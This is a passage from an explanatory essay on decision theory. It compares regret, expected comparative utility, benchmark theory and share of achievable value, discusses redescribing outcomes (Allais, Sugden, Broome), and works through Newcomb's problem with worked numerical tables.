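| B | 0 | 2 | 1.998 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| C | 900 | 0 | 0.9 | – | −2.098 |

C is worse than A in both states, but adding C makes B the winner by cutting A's lead in state 1 from 1,000 to 100.

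Robert's argument for accepting this starts with choices without uncertainty. Suppose an option is worth 100. If the other options are worth −100, choosing one of them instead gives up 200 in value, but if they are worth 99, it gives up only 1. Robert concludes that the option is more worth choosing in the first case. Regret doesn't reflect this difference because it is zero for the best option in both cases.

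He then adds a principle from Wedgwood's *Gandalf's solution to the Newcomb problem* (2011). It is named after Tolkien's wizard, who tells Frodo that we can't decide which times we live in, only what to do with them. Under this principle, a chooser needs to know only how much better or worse each option is than the others within each state, not whether she is in a good state or a bad one. Averaging these comparative utilities across states gives ECU.

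The premise about cost is plausible as an account of how much an agent would lose without the option, but it doesn't follow that this loss should decide between A and B. In state 1, A is worth 1,000 more than B whether or not C is available. Yet adding C shrinks the gap between their comparative utilities in that state from 2,000 to 1,100, while the gap in state 2 stays at 2. The theory therefore gives state 1 less weight when comparing A and B because of an option the agent will not take.

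One of Robert's own examples seems to refute a conjecture in his long-run argument, that his rule always agrees with expected utility over a long series of independent, identical choices. Alice is going for a walk and thinks sun and rain equally likely. An umbrella with rain boots is worth 5 in sun and 8 in rain, and a poncho with rain boots is worth 2 in sun and 10 in rain. Given the other outfits on her menu, his theory recommends the poncho over the umbrella, because the poncho is the best option in rain and the umbrella is the best in neither. Over a thousand such walks, her expected total is 6,000 with the poncho and 6,500 with the umbrella.

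The philosopher Paul Bartha developed the objection about irrelevant alternatives with the example of an assassin who must choose between poison and a dagger. The target is equally likely to be at any of three venues. The poison is worth 12, 6 and 6 at the three venues, and the dagger 3, 12 and 12, so both theories recommend the dagger. The assassin then notices a larger dagger, worth 3, 11 and 12. It is worse than the first dagger at the second venue and equal at the others, but its availability makes ECU favour the poison. Robert admits that this is counterintuitive, but replies that people find it absurd because they are considering which option is rational to prefer instead of which is choiceworthy, as they should.

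This reply depends entirely on his argument for the theory, and the assassin can lose utility by following the theory. In an added calculation, the assassin holds the first dagger and can give up half a unit of utility to swap weapons. While the larger dagger is available, ECU favours swapping to the poison. If someone then takes the larger dagger away, ECU favours giving up another half unit to swap back. The assassin ends up with the weapon he started with and is one unit worse off at every venue.

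Robert argues that people who maximise choiceworthiness are not vulnerable to such money pumps, which are series of choices that lead to a sure loss. But his argument counts a series of choices as a money pump only if they are based on preference, and the assassin still loses a unit under that definition. An assassin who foresaw both offers might refuse the first, but he would need a reason beyond a one-off comparison of his options.

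Robert also discusses the worry that someone could manipulate a decision by inventing options. He proposes ignoring any outcome whose probability is below some threshold close to zero, so that an invented option can't influence the choice through such outcomes. Robert had already given this reply in *Expected comparative utility theory* (2022), using Monton's theory of negligible probabilities.

A probability threshold doesn't help with either example. Each of the assassin's venues has a probability of one third, which is too high to exclude. In the table above, a threshold below 0.001 leaves the reversal in place, while a higher one removes state 1, so B beats A even before C is added. A broker trying to make a sale can usually find an unattractive option whose outcomes are likely enough to pass the threshold.

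### Benchmark theory

Robert restricts his theory to decisions in which the choice is no evidence about the state, so it gives no verdict in Newcomb's problem. Wedgwood designed benchmark theory for problems of this kind. Like CDT, it considers only differences in value between options within a state. Like EDT, it weights each state by its probability given the choice. The blog post *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* describes the rule, which we can write as

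score(A) = Σ P(s given A) × [v(A,s) − b(s)].

Here b(s) is the benchmark, the average value of the options in state s. Wedgwood leaves out from the average any options that don't deserve to be taken seriously, including those that are worse than some other option in every state. The values needn't be utilities. In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Wedgwood argues that rational choices maximise expected goodness rather than a measure of the agent's preferences.

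If we treat dollars as values in Newcomb's problem and keep both options on the menu, the benchmark is $1,000,500 when the million is in the box and $500 when it isn't. In either state, taking both boxes yields $500 more than the benchmark and taking one yields $500 less. Benchmark theory therefore recommends taking both boxes, however reliable the predictor is.

The reason for using an average appears in a different kind of case. Suppose that a nearly infallible predictor has set up one of two states, depending on what she expected the agent to do. The numbers are invented:

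| | She expected A or C | She expected B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 12 |

If only A and B are available, an agent who chooses either one can expect it to be the best choice, so minimising regret with conditional probabilities treats them as equal. Wedgwood, quoted by Robert, objects that this method penalises options for being worse than the best but gives the best option no credit for beating the rest. B beats A by 10 when B is best, while A beats B by only 1 when A is best. With benchmarks of 9.5 when A is best and 5 when B is best, A scores about 0.5 and B about 5, so benchmark theory recommends B.

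Adding C reverses the ranking of A and B. The benchmarks become about 6.3 and 7.3, so A scores 3.7, B scores 2.7 and C scores −6.3. The theory now recommends A because C is available, even though it ranks C last. This reversal can't happen when the agent's choice is no evidence about the state, because the average benchmark is then the same for every option and cancels out, as it does for expected regret.

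Wedgwood could reply that C doesn't deserve to be taken seriously, since anyone who chooses it can expect to get nothing. But C isn't dominated, because it is the best option in the second state. The theory's recommendation therefore depends on exactly which options he excludes. Critics have argued that the theory both endorses and rejects the independence of irrelevant alternatives. They also say it lacks a good reason for excluding weakly dominated options, which are never better than some other option and sometimes worse. Excluding them, they add, may conflict with standard game theory.

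Robert offers a counterexample about degrees of choiceworthiness, taking the values to be utilities. An option worth 100 is available alongside two others. In the first situation, both others are worth −100. In the second, they are worth −500 and 99. He thinks the option is more choiceworthy in the first situation, because in the second the agent could have 99 instead. If we subtract the average of all three options from its value, it scores about 133 in the first situation and 200 in the second. If we exclude the dominated options, its score is the same in both. The higher score in the second situation is a problem only for someone who already shares Robert's view of what the degrees should measure, since the option ranks first in both situations on either theory.

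### Improving an option and worsening its rivals

Even if a measure depends on the menu, we can ask it to respond sensibly when the options on a fixed menu get better or worse. Wilson, in *Two Families of Scale-Invariant Regret, and their Monotonicity Properties*, examined this in 2025 for choices with several objectives, such as price and comfort, where it is uncertain how much weight the user gives to each. Each possible set of weights plays the role of a state. Wilson divides regret by various quantities calculated from the menu, and asks whether an option's score could get worse after any of three changes that ought to favour it:

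- The option itself improves on some objective.
- Other options get worse, but the best value on the menu stays the same.
- The best option gets worse, but remains the best.

Dividing regret by the gap between the best and worst options gives 1 minus the range measure, and it passes all three tests. Dividing regret by the average regret of all the options passes the first two tests, but passes the third only for options that are at least as good as the average.

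A measure that adds up the ranges of the separate objectives, using the same weights, passes only the first. In an invented case with two equally weighted objectives, the options score (4, 4), (6, 6) and (10, 0). The first option has a regret of 4, and the ranges add up to 12, so its relative regret is 1/3. If the third option, which was never the best overall, falls to (6, 0), the ranges add up to 8 and the first option's relative regret rises to 1/2, though its regret is still 4.

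Wilson mentions regret divided by the best value, which is 1 minus the share, but doesn't test it for monotonicity. It passes all three tests as long as the values are positive, because the share rises with the option's own value, falls as the best value rises, and depends on nothing else.

A measure can pass these tests and still depend on the menu. The tests track one option's score in one state, whereas the investor compares two options' average scores. Adding Salvage lowered the expected shares of both Venture and Steady, as stiffer competition should, but it lowered Steady's much more.

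### Destroying an opportunity

The agent's own actions can also change the menu. Suppose Ada knows that if she keeps her orchard, she will harvest 60 of the 100 tonnes it could yield. She could instead dig up most of the trees, leaving a plot like Ben's, and harvest all 10 tonnes it could yield.

| First act | Harvest | Share if we set the benchmark afterwards | Share if we set it beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
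| Keep the orchard | 60 | 60/100 = 0.6 | 60/100 = 0.6 |
| Destroy most of it | 10 | 10/10 = 1 | 10/100 = 0.1 |

If the benchmark is what is achievable after the first act, Ada maximises her share by destroying five sixths of her harvest. Regret has the same defect, since hers would be 40 tonnes if she kept the orchard and 0 if she destroyed it. An agent that reset its benchmark after every act would have a reason to get rid of any opportunity it couldn't fully use. It would also turn down new opportunities of this kind, so Ben would refuse a free orchard from which he expected to harvest 60 tonnes out of 100.

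Setting the benchmark before the first act removes this incentive, because both harvests are then divided by 100 and the larger one has the larger share. Robert's theory also avoids the problem, because he ranks whole choice situations by the expected utility of the best option in each, which gives 100 for the orchard and 10 for the plot. But that ranking does not depend on what Ada will actually do. If she were going to harvest only 5 tonnes from the orchard, Robert's theory would still rank keeping the orchard higher, whereas a benchmark set beforehand would give the plot the larger share, 0.1 compared with 0.05.

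Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, study the same question for agents that minimise regret. They distinguish the menu from which an agent chooses now from the menu against which it measures regret. The second menu may include forgone opportunities, which are plans that were once available but that the agent's earlier acts have ruled out. Halpern and Leung prove that if forgone opportunities stay in the second menu and the agent learns nothing new, it will never reverse its preferences about what to do later. The agent may reverse them if forgone opportunities are removed, as in their example of a student who keeps planning to start work tomorrow.

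The investor can reverse her own plan if she must decide in two steps, first whether to rule out Salvage and then which of the other two businesses to buy. If she follows minimax regret, she plans at the start to rule out Salvage and buy Steady, which has the smallest maximum regret of the three. Once Salvage is gone, Venture has the smaller maximum regret of the remaining two, so she buys Venture instead. If she still counts Salvage when measuring regret, she sticks to her plan.

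Reversals are harder to prevent under minimax regret when the agent receives new information. Halpern and Leung show that keeping forgone opportunities in the menu is then still necessary, but no longer enough without a further condition on the agent's beliefs. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, find a similar problem with statistical rules chosen in advance by minimax regret. A regulator might publish a rule for approving drugs and then want to reject a drug whose trial results satisfy it. Lim and Park show that following the rule still looks best to someone who started from a least favourable prior, a set of probabilities that makes the original problem as hard as possible, and updated it on the data. But the regulator may have no reason to believe those probabilities.

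Expected share does better here if we fix the achievable value in each state at the start, because it then works like expected utility with reweighted states. Learning that some states are impossible multiplies the probabilities of the others by the same factor. Their relative weights don't change, so the agent's plan for the remaining states is still best, although the weights themselves are no better than before.

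A fixed benchmark also makes choices depend on the past in a way that is hard to defend. Suppose two investors with the same beliefs can now choose only between Venture and Steady. One turned down Salvage last week, and the other never had the chance to buy it. If they maximise expected share with benchmarks fixed last week, the first should buy Venture and the second Steady, although each business offers both investors the same prospects. Halpern and Leung note that consequentialists regard it as irrational to care about opportunities that have gone, but reply that people do care about them, for instance when they compare a job offer with what a different career might have brought. That explains why someone might feel regret, but it doesn't give the two investors a reason to make different choices.

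The share also depends on when Ben sets his benchmark. If he set it at 10 tonnes, and a neighbour then unexpectedly gave him an orchard from which he harvested 60, his share would be 600%. He could avoid this by including every possible gift among the states at the start, but he would have to think of them all. And if he has only a small plot because he dug up a large orchard last year, he gets a perfect score if the count starts after he dug it up, but only a tenth if it starts a year earlier, when 100 tonnes were achievable.

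## What an outcome may include

With outcome-based utility, Ben doesn't have to choose a date for his benchmark, because 60 tonnes gets the same number whatever else he could have grown. Ada can also compare the harvest from an orchard she would run badly with the harvest from a plot she would run perfectly, which she needs to do if she is deciding which to take on.

An outcome can include things other than goods, and it can include what happens to other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines outcomes as the objects of non-instrumental preferences, which are the things an agent cares about for their own sake. One of its examples is a parent who would rather die than let his child die. If Ada wants her neighbours to have apples, whether they have apples is part of her outcome. In the strongest version of the account, everything the agent cares about belongs in the outcome,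 so nothing about the menu is left to matter separately.

But some people do care about what they could have achieved. Suppose each tonne Ada harvests adds 1 to her utility, and each tonne she could have grown but didn't subtracts 0.25. If she harvests 60 tonnes when 100 were achievable, her utility is 60 − 0.25 × 40 = 50. She would be happier with 55 tonnes if that was the most she could have grown. A utility function that depends only on tonnage always ranks 60 above 55, so it misrepresents her preferences.

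The standard reply is that "60 tonnes" is too coarse a description of Ada's outcome. We should distinguish "60, having forgone 100" from "60, having forgone nothing better", and give the first a utility of 50 and the second 60. Each outcome then has one fixed utility again, because its description includes whatever Ada cares about in the menu.

### Regret theory

Bell's *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982) applies this reply to money. People don't always choose between gambles as if they were maximising the expected utility of their final wealth, and Bell suggests this may be because money doesn't fully describe what they get. Someone who learns that another option would have paid more may feel regret, and may accept less money to avoid that feeling. Bell argues that including regret makes expected utility theory better at predicting choices, and perhaps more convincing as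 advice.

Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, discusses a similar theory that he and Graham Loomes published in the same year as Bell. Its central idea is that the experience of having one thing depends on what one would have had by choosing differently. As a result, a person's choices between pairs of options can run in a circle. Sugden's example is Cathy, who chooses f over g, g over h, and h over f. The following payoffs, in three equally likely states, are invented to show how this can happen:

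| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| g | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| h | 20 | 0 | 10 |

Suppose that whenever Cathy gets less than the rejected option would have given her, regret lowers the value of her result by the square of the shortfall divided by 20. A shortfall of 10 lowers it by 5, and a shortfall of 20 lowers it by 20. If she chooses f over g, her results in the three states are worth −5, 5 and 20, for an average of 6.7. If she chooses g over f, they are worth 10, 20 and −20, for an average of 3.3. She therefore chooses f, accepting a small regret in two states to avoid a large one in the third. By the same calculation, she chooses g over h and h over f.

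Sugden sees nothing obviously inconsistent in this. Having chosen f over g is a different experience from having chosen f over h. On a view of reason that goes back to David Hume, regret is also a feeling, and so can't be reasonable or unreasonable. Loomes and Sugden, in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, show that, in their generalised version, a person with cyclical preferences between pairs cannot be bankrupted by a money pump. Battigalli (2026) extends the theory to a general class of games.

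Sugden denies that the finer description also brings Cathy back within standard theory, even though it lets "f, having rejected g" and "f, having rejected h" have different utilities. Savage derived utilities from choices, and his proof requires that we can attach any consequence to any state and offer the agent a choice between any two of the resulting acts. But nobody can offer Ada a choice between "60, having forgone 100" and "55, having forgone nothing better". If these are the only two options, she has no 100 tonnes to forgo, and if she takes the 55 she forgoes 60. Sugden concludes that, in Savage's theory, the description of a consequence may not mention the other options, the state in which it occurs or the act that produced it. He adds that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory requires a version of the same assumption.

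Broome replies that preferences can make sense even if no choice could reveal them, because we can understand them as judgements about which outcome is better. Ada can judge that she would be happier with the 55 tonnes. But her utilities then depend on judgements that we can't check against her choices. Alternatively, we can use Richard Jeffrey's theory, which attaches utilities to propositions, including propositions about what the agent does, and doesn't need every artificial combination of state and consequence. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the permitted rescalings in Jeffrey's theory can change probabilities and utilities together, so preferences determine less about either.

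### When every choice maximises something

If there is no limit on what an outcome may include, utility theory is in danger of becoming empty. The argument goes as follows:

1. The description of an outcome may include any feature of the situation, including the menu and the option chosen.
2. An agent may have any preferences at all among outcomes described in this way.
3. Whatever an agent does, we can therefore give a utility of 1 to doing exactly that on that menu, and 0 to doing anything else.
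4. With these utilities, the agent maximises utility every time.

An investor who buys Steady on Monday, swaps it for Venture on Tuesday and burns his money on Wednesday passes this test. The function is also useless as advice, because nobody can write it down without first knowing what he will do.

One response is to accept all four steps but deny that they are a problem. If we already know that Ada wants apples, the claim that she maximises her harvest is substantive and could be false, even though there is another function that she maximises trivially. This is a good response for anyone with independent evidence of what an agent wants. It doesn't help those who, like Savage, define preferences by choices. They need to reject one of the first two premises.

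Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, trace the worry back to early discussions of a problem that the economist Allais published in 1953. Someone draws one of 100 numbered balls and wins a sum in millions of francs. There are two separate choices, one between p1 and q1 and one between p2 and q2:

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
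|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| q1 | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| p2 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| q2 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to choose p1, which is certain to pay 100, and also q2, which offers a much larger prize than p2 at almost the same odds. But the two choices differ only in the last column, where the two options in each choice pay the same. According to Savage's sure-thing principle, that column should make no difference, so a person who chooses p1 should also choose p2.

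A defender of the principle can say that ball 11 brings "0 with regret" under q1 but "0 without regret" under q2, where a zero was likely anyway. The two choices would then involve different outcomes, so the principle wouldn't forbid Allais's pair. Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that on this approach "no longer is zero the same as zero". Amos Tversky warned in 1975 that without constraints on such descriptions, the theory would be empty as an account of both what people do and what they should do.

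Baccelli and Mongin add that the defence fails once someone works out the regret in full. A person who chose p1 or p2 should also feel regret if one of the first ten balls comes up, because she has missed out on 500. Regret depends on how the options compare within each state, and the two choices differ only where the options pay the same, so the regrets are identical in both. Under minimax regret, she should therefore choose either p both times or q both times. The same holds for more sophisticated theories of regret, unless they treat the gambles as separate draws. Expected share also ranks p and q the same way in both choices. By an added calculation that counts a state as a full share if nothing was achievable in it, p scores 0.92 and q 0.99 each time.

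Disappointment works better, because it compares what a person got with what the same option would have paid in other states. The average payoff is 139 for q1 and 50 for q2, so drawing a zero is more disappointing under q1. A theory that accounts for disappointment can recommend Allais's pair of choices, but it violates the sure-thing principle, which the redescription was meant to save. A defender could apply the principle to outcomes that include disappointment, but the principle would then again permit the pair only because the two choices had no relevant outcomes in common.

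### Limits on redescription

Broome proposes limiting the first premise so that we treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice explains that staying at home would look cowardly if he had turned down mountaineering. His preferences are circular unless it is rational to care about this, in which case staying at home is a different outcome depending on what he turned down. Broome also considers limiting the second premise instead. We could then distinguish the two ways of staying at home, but Maurice would have to be indifferent between them unless he had a good reason to prefer one.

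Either limit requires a judgement about whether it is rational for Ada to mind that 100 tonnes were achievable. It seems rational if she lost 40 tonnes by neglecting the pruning. The case is weaker if she could have got those 40 tonnes only by guessing the weather correctly, since no mistake of hers then caused the shortfall.

Broome accepts that these limits have a drawback. Many decision theorists follow Hume in holding that a preference can't be irrational unless it conflicts with the person's other preferences or rests on a false belief, so they can't accept a rule that some differences are not worth caring about. But Broome argues that without such a rule, their consistency conditions don't rule out any pattern of actual choices.

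Baccelli and Mongin object that "rational" is ambiguous in Broome's rule. It could mean that a preference fits with the person's other attitudes, or that those attitudes are justified. They use the economist Amartya Sen's example of a guest who takes the middle piece of cake when there are three sizes, but the smaller piece when there are two. It is enough on the first reading that her choices fit a rule of never taking the largest piece, while the second also requires us to ask whether the occasion called for politeness.

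The philosopher Dreier raises another difficulty: a good reason for a set of choices may not be the agent's own reason. The guest might have picked her cake without thinking. Dreier would distinguish outcomes only if the agent actually prefers one to the other. Baccelli and Mongin consider this the best of the proposed limits, but doubt that we can always apply it. We can ask the guest whether she was being polite, but someone facing Allais's choices may not understand what we mean if we ask whether her two zeros are different outcomes.

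Baccelli and Mongin also complain that the usual redescriptions save consistency conditions only trivially. Suppose the guest chooses between "smaller of two" and "larger of two" on one occasion, and between "smallest", "middle" and "largest of three" on another. The two menus share no options, so she can't violate a condition that compares them. They want the condition to require her choices, not merely to allow them. This seems too demanding if we only want to avoid criticising a sensible guest, but it is fair to ask of anyone who claims to have explained her choices.

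Another option is to leave the outcomes unchanged and accept that rational choices can depend on the menu. A more recent essay, also called *Rational choice*, proposes that choices are rational as long as no series of them leads to a result the agent would have rejected when choosing directly from all the options. This allows some cycles and some menu dependence, but it rules out the choices of a drinker who wants exactly one glass of wine when he considers the whole evening, yet always takes two when the choice is between one and two. Once he has accepted the first glass he will take the second, so he can never end up with just the one he wanted.

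By the same reasoning, the polite guest fails this test if we describe her outcomes only by the size of the cake. She wants the medium piece when all three are on the plate. But if she must first decide whether to give up the largest, she ends up with either the largest or the smallest, because the medium piece becomes the larger of the two left once the largest is gone. To defend her, we still have to say that taking the medium piece means something different when a larger one is on the plate.

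### Putting the share into the outcome

Redescription also changes the dispute about achievable value. Suppose we describe each outcome by two numbers, the value obtained, x, and the achievable value, m. The share of achievable value is then a utility function on outcomes, U(x, m) = x/m, and an agent who maximises its expected value is maximising expected utility. Outcome-based utility in the narrow sense is the function that ignores m, and Ada's regret gives a third function, x − 0.25(m − x). Three cases show how they differ:

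| | x | m | Tonnage only | With Ada's regret | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard, run badly | 60 | 100 | 60 | 50 | 0.6 |
| Large plot, run perfectly | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 1 |
| Small plot, run perfectly | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

If an outcome can include m, we can't reject the share on the ground that it isn't a function of outcomes. We have to decide whether m should count, and how much. Ada's preferences are a reason to count it, but they give little support to the share. She prefers the large plot to the orchard, and strongly prefers the orchard to the small plot. Someone whose preferences match the share would prefer the small plot to the orchard and be indifferent between the two plots. Someone could have such preferences, but ordinary regret is not evidence that people do.

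Regret can still make a smaller menu better. *Regret theory and the tyranny of choice* (Hepburn and Irons, 2007) adds regret to three models of search and finds that, beyond a certain number of options, more options lower the agent's utility. Ada has a similar reason to prefer the large plot. But her regret is proportional to the shortfall, so expected regret ranks the options on a given menu the way expected utility does, and the best option stays the same. Only disproportionate regret, like Cathy's, can change choices within a menu.

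Whether to model regret in the utility function or in the decision rule is also a practical question. The philosopher Schwarz would keep the ordinary rule of maximising expected utility and put constraints on the utility function. He notes that Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, call this way of modelling regret "utterly unpractical", and he concedes that it may sometimes be easier to define utility over material goods and change the rule. Both methods can describe the same choices, so we can't tell from convenience alone whether Ada should care about the missing 40 tonnes.

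The answer depends on what the number is for. If utility represents Ada's preferences, m counts exactly as much as it matters to her. If it guides her choices, the same is true unless we accept a limit like Broome's and find her regret unreasonable. A grader, such as a bank that wants to know how well she manages land, may have a reason to use m even if Ada doesn't care about it. But the grader should divide tonnes by tonnes. Dividing Ada's utility of 50 by the 100 she would have had from a full harvest counts the shortfall twice and gives 0.5 instead of 0.6.

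### Outcomes the agent caused

People can also care how an outcome came about. Suppose frost threatens Ada's crop of 60 tonnes. She can get up and light the heaters, or stay in bed, in which case her hired hand will certainly light them. The harvest is the same either way. Getting up is as bad for her as losing 2 tonnes, but saving the crop herself is worth 5 tonnes to her. If we count only the harvest and the effort, getting up is worth 58 and staying in bed is worth 60. If the outcome includes who saved the crop, getting up is worth 63.

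This preference doesn't make her utility depend on the menu, since "60, saved by me" can have the same value whatever else she could have done. But it conflicts with Savage's framework as Sugden interprets it, because the description of the outcome mentions the act. Savage must be able to attach any consequence to any act, and Ada can't save the crop herself by staying in bed.

Including "by me" in an outcome also comes close to the trivial utility function, which makes each act part of its own outcome. It therefore needs a better justification than that it fits what the agent did. One justification is that many people would rather play a piece of music than hear a recording of it, and many would refuse to do harm themselves even if someone else would otherwise do the same harm. These concerns are familiar and apply across many choices, unlike a preference for whatever one happened to do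 on a particular day.

However, Ada's wish to save the crop herself can mean that she wants to cause its survival or that she wants to make a difference to whether it survives. If she gets up and lights the heaters, she causes the crop to survive but makes no difference, because the hired hand would have saved it anyway. If she values making a difference, getting up is worth only 58, and she should stay in bed. Her utility then depends on a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, much as a share of achievable value does, but she compares the harvest with what it would have been if she had stayed in bed rather than with the best she could have achieved.

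## How causal structure decides what was achievable

We have to know what Ada's getting up caused to say what the harvest would have been if she had stayed in bed. We also have to know what her actions would cause to say how much she could have harvested at most. Suppose she left her trees unpruned and got 60 tonnes, while the pruned orchards in her district averaged 100. Pruning may have raised their harvests. Or perhaps the farmers with good soil are the ones who prune, and pruning would have done nothing for Ada's trees. She got 60 of an achievable 100 tonnes if pruning works on her soil, but 60 of an achievable 60 if it doesn't.

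With outcome-based utility, 60 tonnes is worth the same in both cases. Causation matters only when Ada chooses, through the probabilities she uses to decide whether to prune next February. If utility is the share of achievable value, causation also affects the utility itself, because the best available value depends on what would have happened if Ada had chosen differently. If an agronomist convinces her that pruning is useless on her soil, her utility from last year's harvest rises from 0.6 to 1, even though the harvest is still 60 tonnes.

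### Newcomb's problem in shares

The difference matters most in Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has already put either $1,000,000 or nothing in an opaque box, which sits beside a transparent box containing $1,000. If we hold the contents fixed, the most anyone can get is $1,001,000 when the million is there and $1,000 when it isn't.

| | Million in the box | Opaque box empty | Expected share, predictor 90% reliable |
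|---|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | 1,000,000/1,001,000 = 0.999 | 0/1,000 = 0 | 0.9 |
| Take both boxes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These shares and those below are this report's own calculations. The philosophers who debate the problem discuss opportunities, losses and riches, but none of them divides by the achievable value.

When the predictor is right, a one-boxer (someone who takes only the opaque box) gets 0.999 of the money available, while a two-boxer gets all of it, though that is only $1,000. The last column of the table weights the shares by the probabilities of the contents given the choice, as EDT recommends, and taking both boxes still comes out ahead. Two-boxing yields the maximum share whatever the opaque box contains, so no probabilities of any kind could give one-boxing a higher expected share.

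In dollars, the same weights favour one-boxing, with an expected $900,000 against $101,000. An evidentialist (a supporter of EDT) who adopted this utility function would therefore become a two-boxer without changing her decision rule, because the causalist verdict is already built into the utility. Regret has the same effect, since one-boxing has a regret of $1,000 in both columns and two-boxing has none.

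Leaving the $1,000 behind lowers the share by about 0.001 when the million is in the box, and from 1 to 0 when the box is empty. Nearly all of the one-boxer's shortfall in expected share therefore comes from the 10% of cases in which the predictor is wrong.

Now suppose the agent's disposition, her settled tendency to choose one way or the other, can vary, and the predictor responds to it. If the predictor never errs, a one-boxing disposition yields $1,000,000 and a two-boxing disposition yields $1,000. The achievable value is $1,000,000 for everyone, so the one-boxer's share of it is 1. The two-boxer's share falls from 1 to 0.001, even though both agents receive the same amounts as before.

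This second benchmark divides every payoff by the same $1 million, so the shares stay proportional to the dollar amounts. CDT still recommends taking both boxes to someone whose boxes are already full or empty, and EDT still recommends taking one. The benchmark therefore doesn't build in EDT's answer the way the first one does.

An evidentialist could also keep the share but divide the table into different columns, according to whether the predictor was right:

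| | Prediction right (0.9) | Prediction wrong (0.1) | Expected dollars | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 | $900,000 | 0.9 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $101,000 | 0.1 |

The expected dollars are the same as before, but the expected shares have reversed. For a two-boxer who found an empty box, the achievable value is $1,000,000 if we hold fixed that the prediction was right, but $1,000 if we hold the boxes' contents fixed. EDT didn't have to decide which columns to use, but an evidentialist who uses shares does, and she must justify her choice without assuming her answer to Newcomb's problem.

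### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One possible reason to one-box is that one-boxers mostly go home with a million and two-boxers mostly with a thousand. The one-boxers ask the two-boxers why, if they are so smart, they aren't rich. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis replies for the two-boxers that they never had a choice about whether to have a million. He says the million wasn't there when they chose, because the predictor had reserved the riches for irrational people.

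This is the opportunity defence, which attributes the two-boxer's poverty to what was available to her rather than to her choice. Lewis doesn't use a ratio, but his point amounts to saying that she got a perfect share of what was achievable.

Lewis hoped both sides could at least agree that a good enough predictor can make irrational people rich, whatever rationality turns out to be. He decided they can't, because no predictor can set up a game that rewards whatever EDT counts as irrational. Suppose a predictor changes his rule and announces that he will leave the million only for people he expects to make the choice EDT counts as irrational. If that choice is taking one box, then taking one box is excellent evidence of a million, so EDT recommends it. The same happens if the choice is taking both. If EDT is indifferent between them, the predictor never leaves a million, so taking both boxes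 is better by $1,000 and EDT isn't indifferent after all.

An evidentialist can therefore never know as she chooses, the way a two-boxer does, that a predictor has richly rewarded the choice she rejects. Lewis concludes that the two sides are at a standoff, in which one-boxers can consistently go on thinking that their riches prove something and two-boxers can consistently deny it.

Saying that the predictor rewards irrationality adds nothing to his defence. Greene (2018) points out in *Success-First Decision Theories* that the predictor pays people for a predicted one-box choice, and whether that choice is irrational is the question in dispute. But the two-boxer can drop the charge of irrationality and keep the claim about opportunity, which later authors have tried to test.

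### Equal opportunity

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, supports the defence with a game he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but an observer fills the opaque one if she judges that the player has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and makes $1,000,000. Green, who doesn't, takes both and makes $1,000. Everyone agrees that Blue is throwing away $1,000 a month and that his wealth comes from his eyes. Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor works from a brain scan and fills the box for people with a certain neural property. One-boxers tend to have the property, so he thinks we should attribute their riches to it, as we attribute Blue's to his eyes.

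The evidentialist has a good answer to this. Blue knows the colour of his eyes before he chooses, so his choice tells him nothing about the box, and EDT agrees that he should take both. For someone who doesn't know what the scan showed, her choice is evidence about it. So comparing players' winnings can mislead us when the players have different information, but in Newcomb's problem they have the same information.

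Wells accepts that riches sometimes indicate rationality, provided everyone had an equal opportunity. He takes a person's circumstances to be a dependency hypothesis in Lewis's sense, which the agent can't affect. He then looks for a game in which both sides face the same circumstances and EDT still loses money.

In his game, someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The player may take the box free or, absurdly, pay $3,000 for it. After the toss, a predictor forecasts whether the player will pay, and sets a light:

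| | She expects the player to pay | She expects the player to take it free |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque in the box | tosses a coin | light on |
| Bill in the box | light off | tosses a coin |

The player may look at the light before choosing, or hand over $2,000 to choose without looking. Suppose the predictor is never wrong. If an evidentialist sees that the light is on, she reasons that if she pays, the predictor must have expected it, and the light could then be on only if the box holds a cheque. Paying therefore means a certain gain of $3,000. Taking the box free leaves a one-third chance of the bill and is worth about $2,667 on average, so she pays. If the light is off, she expects to lose about $3,667 by paying and is certain to lose $4,000 by taking the box free, so she pays again.

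Before she looks, however, the cheque is as likely as the bill whatever she does. Taking the box free is worth $1,000 on average, and paying for it loses $2,000. She can foresee that she will pay for the box if she sees the light, so she pays $2,000 to avoid seeing it, takes the box free and loses $1,000 a month on average. A causalist looks at the light, ignores it, takes the box free and gains $1,000 a month. The coin toss determined what was in both players' boxes before the predictor did anything, so neither can complain of having had worse opportunities than the other.

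The share of achievable value can't be used to score this game as it stands, because the best possible result is negative when the box contains the bill. Regret works better. It is $2,000 every month for her and zero for the causalist.

One reply is that the evidentialist does worse because she can't bind herself in advance to look and then take the box for free. Wells answers that the causalist can't bind herself either and still does better, so this inability can't explain the gap between them.

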